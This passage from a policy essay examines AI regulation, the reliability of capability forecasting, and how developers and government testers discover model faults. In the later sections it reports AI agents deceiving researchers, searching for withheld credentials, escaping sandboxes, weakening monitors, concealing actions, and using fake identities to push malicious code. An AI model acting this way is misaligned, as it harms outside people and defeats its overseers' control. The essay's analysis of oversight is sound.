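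Hadfield and Clark say the agencies failed because they were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. Their second warning is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. American regulators had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate. Hadfield and Clark conclude that private regulators need a well-funded government watching them. They also expect rival regulators to report each other's cheating, which would help when someone in the trade can see the cheating.

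Under Ball's main safeguard, if the commission revokes a private body's licence for serious misconduct, every developer that body certified loses its protection from lawsuits, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how likely the loss is. Suppose losing the protection would cost a developer $100 million, and there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a disaster leads the commission to revoke the licence. Using the lax body then costs the developer an average of $1 million a year. A developer that saves $5 million a year through lighter oversight will still choose it. Audits that discover misconduct before a disaster would raise the chance of losing the protection, so this safeguard also depends on the commission's ability to recognise poor oversight.

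The small number of frontier AI developers is a further difficulty. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three companies could not support a competitive market of regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. With so few companies, revoking one licence could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so a government might hesitate to do it. A global market would add clients, but only if other countries adopted the system.

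Private regulators also need money and staff, and much of both would come from the industry. Ball suggests making their employees sell any shares in AI companies, limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience, and keeping people who recently worked for developers off the boards. California lets verifiers accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This stops a company from directly paying for a favorable report, but a company that dislikes its report can still hire a different verifier the next year.

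Testing can make verifiers depend on developers in other ways. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, used $400,000 of AI processing to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a website where people share models. OpenAI paid for the processing, as Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that none relies on a single developer. This would give them less reason to please the companies they assess. It would also weaken the competition for clients that is supposed to make private regulators inventive, unless whoever controls the funding can tell which evaluators do good work. An insurer, by contrast, has its own money at stake when a client causes harm.

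## How well developers can predict capabilities

Developers can forecast some things about a model quite accurately before they train it. But Howell and Depp both doubt that anyone can know what next year's models will be able to do. Insurers setting premiums, regulators choosing tests and developers planning releases would all like to know this. People who disagree about how much developers can foresee often have different forecasts in mind.

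A developer can try to forecast a model's training loss, which is its average error in predicting text, or its average scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions used to compare models. It can also try to forecast whether a model will have a particular ability, such as breaking into a company's network, or when some model will first have it. Forecasts of loss are the most reliable. Forecasts of particular abilities and their dates are much less reliable, though they matter most to the public.

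### Training loss

At each point in its training text, a model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 25 per cent gives 1.39. These losses are averaged over a large amount of text, and a lower average means better predictions.

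This average falls in a regular way as models grow. The most widely used formula, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues explain in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), is:

L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Developers find the other five numbers by fitting the formula to smaller training runs. The number e is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds weights and tokens.

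The computing power for a training run is roughly proportional to N times D. Suppose, for illustration, that α and β are both 0.3. A developer that uses ten times as much computing power, and divides it well between a larger model and more text, will reduce the part of the loss above e by about 29 per cent. Another tenfold increase will reduce the remainder by about 29 per cent.

Fitting the formula takes more skill than this suggests. The two best-known studies contradicted each other. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should add weights much faster than text, so developers trained several early language models on too little text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, show how easily researchers can miss the pattern. They trained small models with many combinations of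 settings, such as how far each correction adjusts the weights. With 4 or 16 combinations for each size of model, they could not fit a reliable formula. With 64 they found a clear but imprecise pattern, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to much larger models.

A company that has run hundreds of these experiments therefore has a forecast that outsiders cannot easily reproduce. The forecast is local knowledge in Hayek's sense, although the company could write it down in one line.

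### Why loss does not settle the rest

A model's loss is an average over billions of tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on multiplying large numbers correctly. If a model that couldn't do this learned to do it perfectly, the loss on those tokens might fall from 5 to 0, but the average would fall by only 0.00005, which is too small a change to notice on the loss curve.

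Loss carries some information about abilities. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have much the same abilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. But this lets a developer infer a model's abilities only from another model that has already reached the same loss. For a frontier model with a lower loss than any before it, no such model exists.

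Researchers have tried to find formulas that link loss to scores on downstream tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a previous study. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, scores improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line closely after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores either fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

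Even a smooth trend could depend on details of the experiment. When researchers compared two training datasets, the one that looked better for answering questions sometimes depended on the text they used to measure the loss. In another case, two teams tested their models on the same common-sense questions but made slightly different choices, including how many answers the models could choose from. One team's scores rose and fell irregularly, while the other's followed a smooth line.

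The 39 per cent figure comes from one collection of tasks and isn't a general success rate for forecasts. Lourie and colleagues also say the problem may lie in current practice, which better methods could improve. But their results show that a developer can't assume a trend exists for a task it hasn't checked.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difficulty, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. A model gets a mark if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than each of the wrong ones, so its score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers.

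For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 30 per cent and the three wrong answers 25, 25 and 20 per cent, and so get the question right. A larger model might give the correct answer 40 per cent but one wrong answer 45 per cent, and so get the question wrong. A forecaster would have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues think that scaling laws for wrong answers might be possible. But their explanation covers multiple-choice tests, and the abilities that worry regulators most involve long tasks with no list of answers to choose from.

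### Better forecasts of average scores

Other researchers have had more success. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict scores directly from the computing power used in training. Their formula is:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. C is computing power, and A and α are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. If every tenfold increase in computing power halves the right-hand side, a model that starts with 6 per cent of answers correct would reach 25, 50, 71 and then 84 per cent over four such increases. Scores rise quickly in the middle and level off near the top, as they often do in practice.

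Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tested the formula in 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights. They fitted it to the smaller training runs and used it to predict scores on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems. Methods that predicted the loss first and then the score did worse, because errors in the first prediction made the second less accurate.

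These forecasts are good, but they hold only if the mix of training data stays the same. When the Apple team trained models on general web text, the models did no better than chance at programming and mathematics. The formula also covers only the initial training on text, and later training can change the scores a great deal. The team fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore forecast how an ability will grow after it has begun to show, but it cannot give much warning of an ability that smaller models lack.

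In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted test scores with a small neural network instead of a fixed formula. They trained it on the records of thousands of test scores from open models so that it could learn the many patterns that progress follows. They then gave it the first 20 per cent of new training runs, and it predicted the rest. On 66 tasks, its predictions were wrong by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 points for a standard formula, even though they gave that formula the true future loss. The network also gave a range for each prediction. These ranges were meant to contain 80 per cent of the results and contained 77.6 per cent.

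All three researchers who had called scaling laws unreliable in 2025 also worked on this paper. They had mainly criticized simple formulas, and they now argue that a more flexible method can overcome many of the problems. But the tests covered only multiple-choice tasks and open models with at most 12 billion weights. The network also needs data from the beginning of a training run, so it can't help a developer decide whether to start one.

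Other forecasting methods are also improving. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) finds indirect measures that track test scores and extrapolates them from early results to about four times the computing power. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible formula that extrapolates loss and task scores considerably more accurately than earlier formulas on the tasks studied.

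OpenAI, a frontier developer, has also made this kind of forecast publicly. Krajewski and colleagues report that it predicted GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. The average followed a smooth curve, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones.

Average scores are easier to forecast than individual capabilities because errors on separate questions partly cancel out, as a fire insurer's errors about separate houses do in Knight's example. For these averages, developers now have a record of similar cases and can measure how accurate their forecasts are, so Howell goes too far in describing the whole subject as Knightian uncertainty. But a regulator worried about biological weapons needs a forecast of one specific capability, where errors don't cancel out in this way.

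### The dispute over emergence

Researchers have argued about sudden abilities since 2022, when Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised programming as examples. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that models showed almost no ability on one arithmetic task until training used about 10^22 calculations, after which accuracy began to climb. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues contrasted the "predictability" of general improvement with the "surprise" of particular abilities.

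In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps were artefacts of how researchers scored the tests. If a test gives a mark only for a completely correct answer, a model may improve steadily for a long time without gaining any marks. When researchers gave credit for partial progress on the same tasks, scores often rose smoothly.

Small improvements on each step of a task can produce a large rise in success on the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will finish the task only 12 per cent of the time, because 0.90^20 is about 0.12. At 95 per cent per step it will succeed 36 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent it will succeed 82 per cent of the time. Somebody who tests only whole tasks sees the model go from usually failing to usually succeeding, although its accuracy on each step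 has risen by only nine percentage points. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one, so real models may do better.

This gives developers a good reason to measure steps as well as finished tasks. But abilities that appear suddenly can still be harmful, because many real harms depend on finishing the task. If an attacker gets through 19 of the 20 stages needed to reach a hospital's patient records, the records are still safe. The public therefore has reason to care about the share of tasks finished, which is the measure that jumps.

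Longer tasks also make forecasting harder. On a task with 200 steps, success rates of 99, 99.5 and 99.9 per cent per step give overall success rates of about 13, 37 and 82 per cent. A developer could forecast the success rate per step to within one percentage point and still not know whether the model would usually fail or succeed.

Later research supported neither side completely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have also found sharp changes in measures that give partial credit, in the loss on individual examples, and inside networks during a single training run. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a network works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that anyone claiming an emergent ability score it continuously where possible,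 separate easy questions from hard ones, and look for signs inside the network that appear before the jump.

### Predicting when an ability will arrive

Signs inside a network might even show when an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on small networks and a simple ability called induction, which means recognising that a sequence is repeating and copying what came next the last time. Before a network can do this, part of it usually learns to look back at the previous token. Howe used the appearance of this simpler mechanism as a warning that induction would soon follow.

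In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting points, the alarm came a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15 per cent of the run. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step range for when the ability would appear, and the other 15 all fell inside it. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on two new set-ups, where it was right in 10 of 10 runs on one and 9 of 10 on the other. Watching the training loss gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the ability was already appearing.

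Howe also tried to make the method fail. In one set of 10 runs, the network could learn to look back at the previous token but could not learn induction, and the alarm went off in all 10. Combining the alarm with a second signal removed these false alarms. Halving the network's learning speed more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability, although the gap stayed close to a constant fraction of the total time.

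This is stronger evidence of foresight than we might expect from Ball's argument about networks that nobody designed. But Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know. To apply the method to hacking or biology, researchers would first have to find out what to look for inside the network. A warning partway through training would also go first to the developer, because outsiders cannot see inside an unfinished model.

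### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose computer hacking skills were a well-documented surprise. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision.

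Anthropic tested whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox web browser into working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, Anthropic ran models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the results for severity from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and got no further, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten separate targets. Only a month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. This was a fair description of Opus 4.6, but it did not indicate how well the next model would write exploits.

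The rise from 2 to 181 makes the improvement look larger than it was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a version of the Firefox test with 250 trials, in which almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Once a model can exploit those two, it can go from almost no successes to a great many, like the model in the 20-step example. The improvement was still real, since Mythos Preview exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and unreliably. Mythos Preview also stayed ahead of the earlier models when Anthropic removed the two easiest flaws from the test.

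Early signs during training suggested to Anthropic that the model would have very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first such review, before letting its staff use an early version widely. But by its account, the leap in hacking ability showed up in tests of the model. Anthropic had forecast the general pattern, in Hayek's sense, but does not report having forecast this particular ability.

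Anthropic also compared the model's general ability with the company's past progress, using a single score based on hundreds of benchmarks. It estimated that recent progress had been 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when it assumed the faster progress began. The uncertainty is large, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model properly. Anthropic did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

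Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers, and it withheld the details from the public. A developer in this position can predict better than outsiders, because it can expect its next model to be above the trend, while someone extrapolating from published scores can't account for a secret discovery. Even so, the company did not know which abilities the discovery would produce.

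For *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and drew a trend line through the results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

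Epoch found clear evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap in writing exploits, but less clear evidence that it was a leap in finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the increase may partly reflect people looking harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

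Epoch estimates that someone extending the trend would have expected a model this good at exploits around November 2026. That error is fairly small for a technology forecast, but it would have been serious for anyone who planned to have protections ready by the autumn. Epoch also estimated the trend afterwards, partly from harder benchmarks that came out after the model. Many of the benchmarks in use when Anthropic announced the model were too easy to show how far ahead it was.

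Even tests of the model itself could mislead. Epoch notes that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, so anyone who judged the finished model by the early version would have underestimated it.

### The record of outside forecasters

Forecasts by outside panels are easier to check because the panels publish their numbers before the results are known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some were experts in AI, biology, climate or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions in many fields. By mid-2025, the institute could check 38 of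 the questions, and the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. They had forecast the best scores that models would reach by June 2025 in competition mathematics, general exam questions and reading comprehension. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), the experts had given the actual results probabilities of only 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. The superforecasters did worse on these questions. Forecasting experience evidently did not make up for a limited understanding of the technology, though the experts did not understand it well enough either.

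Forecasters in a later survey made the opposite error on one benchmark. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, most made about a year ahead. The group expected the best model to solve 88 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the end of the year, which was too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group was about right on benchmarks overall but underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

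The AI Futures Project had made a similar mistake in *AI 2027*, its scenario of very rapid progress. It predicted that the top score on the same test would rise from 72 per cent to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, puts the best actual score at 74.5 per cent. One survey participant, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks, and much too pessimistic about revenue.

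The forecasts in these records erred in both directions, so a government could not simply correct for a steady bias. The 2022 panel expected too little progress over three years, while the SWE-bench forecasters expected too much over one year. Some of the 2025 forecasters also had an advantage, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. Advocates of precaution therefore can't assume that AI will always move faster than people expect, and defenders of restraint can't dismiss every alarming forecast as hype.

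Outsiders could judge developers' foresight if companies had to file forecasts before each large training run. A company might predict the range in which its model would score on each of a list of dangerous abilities, then publish the results later. After a few models, outsiders could tell which predictions deserved trust. This would cost little. A company might choose wide ranges to avoid being wrong, so a fair scoring system would have to reward precision as well as accuracy.

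Very few published forecasts concern a particular danger. In one exception, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters about AI and epidemics. Most of the experts did not expect AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025. A law timed to their forecast would have taken effect about five years late. An if-then rule of the kind Winter and Bullock propose would have avoided that mistake, provided somebody tested whether AI had crossed the threshold.

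## Who finds out what a finished model does

Developers can fail to predict an ability and still see it first, because they test and use a new model before anyone outside the company can. They lose that advantage when the ability appears only in situations their tests do not reproduce.

### Tests inside the company

OpenAI learned enough about one model from internal tests to cancel its release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, but shelved the model shortly before the launch. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) adds that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's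 researchers and took actions outside the tasks they had set. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

So developers do sometimes act on bad news even when doing so hurts them. But outsiders learned about these faults only because OpenAI and journalists disclosed them, and can't tell how often companies find similar faults and release the model anyway.

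Tests can also leave the developer unsure what its model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI presumably knew more about Astra than anyone else did, but it could not settle the question, so it expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

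### Faults that appeared in internal use

Anthropic's 24-hour review of an early version of Mythos Preview consisted of about a dozen quick checks run in parallel. In one, staff replayed a week of real programming requests. In another, security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights, and it refused. The reviewers found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended letting employees use the model.

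Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents while its own staff were using the model, nearly all with early versions. A researcher asked the model to stop one test running on a shared server, and it stopped everybody's similar tests, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another employee asked for help with some internal code, and the model posted it on a public web page. Several times it searched for passwords and other credentials that the company had deliberately withheld. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the most concerning behaviour came from complex internal work, "not our evaluation suite".

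Part of the explanation is the number of sessions. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a one-in-five chance of appearing in the company's main automated audit, which runs 2,300 simulated sessions. Employees who run 100,000 sessions between them would see it about ten times.

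The simulated sessions also differed from real work. The incidents tended to happen in long sessions on computers with network access, which Anthropic's auditing software has trouble imitating. Limiting access to a small group made the review safer but reduced the variety of tasks the model faced. In about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test. Good behaviour in those transcripts may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in real work.

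Anthropic had seen milder versions of the problem during training. In about one in 10,000 training episodes, the model got around network restrictions and downloaded data that let it take a shortcut. The company could not tell what this would mean in real use. After the incidents, it added training exercises that penalised destructive shortcuts and attempts to gain extra permissions. Later versions did much better, though Anthropic does not think the behaviour is entirely gone.

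The people on the spot made these discoveries, as Hayek would have expected, but they worked for the developer. Anthropic's employees used the model heavily, and the company ran software that searched records of their sessions for problems. A small group of outside partners also tried the model and reported no serious incidents. A company that sells tin has no such records of what its customers do with the metal.

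Other developers have had similar surprises. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. In a few cases, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic concealed what they had done or weakened the systems meant to monitor them. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that models at Anthropic and Meta had broken out of sandboxes, which are computers sealed off for testing. These disclosures show that the problem is not limited to one company. They are less useful for judging how common it is, because they don't count the sessions that went well or the incidents the companies missed.

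Anthropic and OpenAI now test for such behaviour earlier. OpenAI makes its models pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them, and Anthropic plans to repeat its 24-hour review for future models. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one of those larger runs on 28 August, under new security requirements.

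Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that tests before release are necessary but cannot be the main means of control. They would put more weight on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and responding to incidents. This is a problem for approval schemes that rely on a fixed set of tests, since Anthropic's own tests missed the worst behaviour. A regulator could partly address this by asking for records of monitored internal use as well as test results.

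Some faults are almost impossible to discover from the finished model. Anthropic found that a technical error in about 8 per cent of Mythos Preview's training episodes had let the scoring software read the reasoning the model writes before it answers. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to write what scores well, which would make the reasoning less useful to people checking it for signs of trouble. Anthropic does not know how much this affected Mythos Preview. The same error had occurred in the training of two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and outside testers of those models would have had no reason to suspect it.

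### What government testers can see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined Mythos Preview's hacking skills separately from Anthropic. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, the simpler of which requires the model to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

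The harder test is a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It did not finish a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment. AISI's networks had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

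AISI later received a newer version of the model, which finished the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With only ten attempts per version, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on the first simulation, but Epoch AI also found a large gap between the early version and the one Anthropic gave its partners. AISI's first published results probably understated what those partners already had, because an outside tester can examine only the version that the developer hands over.

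AISI also found a weakness that was easy to miss in Anthropic's mostly favourable results. It gave Mythos Preview records of tasks in which the earlier steps were already leading towards sabotage. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, the model continued the sabotage about twice as often as earlier models did, usually covertly, although it did not start any sabotage unprompted. Testers with different methods find different faults, which is a reason to have several testers.

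A government body can also compare companies better than a developer can. Any developer can test a competitor's released model, but it normally can't get an unreleased one, or one with the misuse filters switched off. AISI has had both from more than one developer, so it can track the whole industry with the same set of tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the hacking tasks the best models could reliably complete were doubling in length every eight months, measured by the time a human expert would need. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so these tests had also become too easy.

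On some subjects, government officials also have local knowledge that a developer's engineers lack. A company cannot fully test whether its model gives away nuclear weapons designs, because the designs are classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic announced the filter in August 2025.

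Some legal scholars object more broadly that Hayek compared markets with a single planner who has to hold every fact in one mind, and that no real government works like that. Agencies negotiate rules with the people affected and give them seats on advisory bodies. The American commission that advises on childhood vaccines, for example, includes health experts, lawyers, officials and parents whose children suffered vaccine injuries. These scholars also think that people who know their own circumstances thoroughly may miss what is happening elsewhere, so a central body that collects information from many of them can see things that none of them can, as AISI does through its comparisons. They acknowledge that an industry can capture officials without corruption, because officials who get most of their information from the industry come to share its views. AISI is exposed to this because it depends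 on developers for access to their models.

### When the testers are surprised

AISI discovered by accident that agents it was testing had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a computer that was running a routine hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models, giving them open access to the internet and switching off the developers' filters. Agents took unauthorised action in ten of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions (separate from OpenAI's 19 cases), 17 by Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

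In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. A second independent tester reported similar behaviour by Anthropic and OpenAI models in early August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

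AISI had not expected anything so serious. When models were weaker, it had accepted the risk of giving them open internet access, and it admits it was too slow to reconsider. Some instructions also contained errors that made the task look impossible by permitted means, though agents misbehaved in some runs without those errors. AISI does not yet know to what extent the agents treated the situation as fictional. The incident is still better evidence than a bare list of cases, because AISI published the number of runs, the conditions and its own mistakes.

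### What users find out

Organisations that used Mythos Preview on their own software learned things that no general test could have revealed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new types of flaw. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which both sell network security, found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. According to Epoch AI, this helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

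Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, was less impressed. The model found one minor problem in curl, and he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Stenberg (2026), *curl up 2026 summary*, describes how the security reports he receives have changed. For a long time, many were worthless AI-generated text, and the project stopped paying rewards for finding bugs. Around March 2026, the reports turned into what he calls "high quality chaos". That was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so other tools probably caused most of the improvement.

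Curl is an unusual case, because its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools and there may have been little left to find. But they could also judge whether a finding was worth having. In another AI bug-finding effort, 41 of 45 findings identified real problems. That would be an excellent score on a benchmark, but Stenberg thought most of the problems trivial because no user had ever run into them. Eleven findings still needed attention when he wrote, and he was considering dropping out. The work of reading all 45 fell to the maintainers rather than to the company whose tool produced them.

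Outsiders sometimes find that a released model can do more than people realised. After Anthropic published examples of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, a security start-up called AISLE tested small models that anyone can download on some of them. It reported that these models could recognise several of the flaws. This suggests that part of the ability was already publicly available before Anthropic restricted access to its own model. The result does not show that the small models match Mythos Preview, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program without knowing where to look. AISLE had a commercial reason to publish its discovery, but a criminal who discovered the same thing would have kept it secret.

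### How far the knowledge is dispersed

Knowledge about what a frontier model can do is much more concentrated than the knowledge in Hayek's examples, such as tin, about which tens of thousands of people know something useful. Before a model's release, only the developer, a few testers and perhaps some partners can learn much about it, and only the developer has the training records and the logs of its employees' sessions. Hayek's claim that the relevant facts are scattered too widely to collect applies only weakly here, because an official could get most of them from a handful of organisations, if those organisations were able and willing to share them.

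Knowledge about what a model does to other people is more dispersed. During the July incident, AISI had a complete record of the agent's actions but had not yet looked at it. The maintainer saw suspicious code from strangers and had no obvious way to know that an AI agent in a government laboratory had sent it. GitHub, the website where this happened, could confirm that the activity broke its rules, and Anthropic knew how it had trained the model. AISI combined this information only after its own alarm went off. If the agent had belonged to a criminal, nobody with the complete record would have come forward.

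No arrangement for sharing knowledge would have warned AISI, because as far as it knew, no model had deceived real people in this way without being told to. Discoveries like this tend to come from monitoring long sessions of real or realistic work. Before release, most of that work happens inside the companies that build the models.

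## Whether developers' knowledge can be passed to regulators

Regulators usually learn what an AI company has discovered about its models only if the company tells them. Hayek's case for deferring to the person on the spot assumes that passing knowledge on would take too much work, as it would for a shipper who had to report every half-empty hold. But if an AI company can describe a danger in two pages, officials can require it to do so, and their lack of knowledge is no longer a reason to leave the decision to the company.

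### What fits in a report

Some facts about a model are easy to pass to regulators. The computing power used to train it is a single number. Test results are also short. AISI's finding that Mythos Preview finished a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts takes one sentence, plus a description of the test. Incidents need more explanation, but engineers can usually reconstruct what an agent did from its logs.

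Research judgement is much harder to pass on to regulators. An experienced researcher may sense that a training run is going wrong, or that one idea out of several will work at a larger scale, without being able to explain why. A law could make the researcher report a probability that the next model will be able to help design a virus, but officials would still lack the experience behind that estimate.

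Companies also know things that they could easily report but would rather not. Anthropic withheld the research advances behind Mythos Preview, for instance, because they are commercially valuable. Hayek's argument is about the difficulty of communicating knowledge, so it doesn't apply to such secrets. To get them, officials need legal powers and a way to keep them confidential.

### When a company does not know its own risk

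Economists who study regulation usually assume that the company knows something the regulator doesn't. Their standard remedy is a screening menu, a set of terms that leads different kinds of company to choose different options. Car insurers similarly offer a cheap policy that makes the driver pay the first part of any claim. Drivers who know they are careful tend to take it.

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed a menu of regulatory options for AI companies in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2026. As the blogger aritang summarises it, companies could choose light rules in return for opening themselves fully to a certified auditor, or keep their secrets and accept strict liability, which means paying for any harm they cause, even if they were careful. Fryer objects that laws such as New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act put the same burden on everyone, and so produce paperwork without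 revealing which companies are dangerous.

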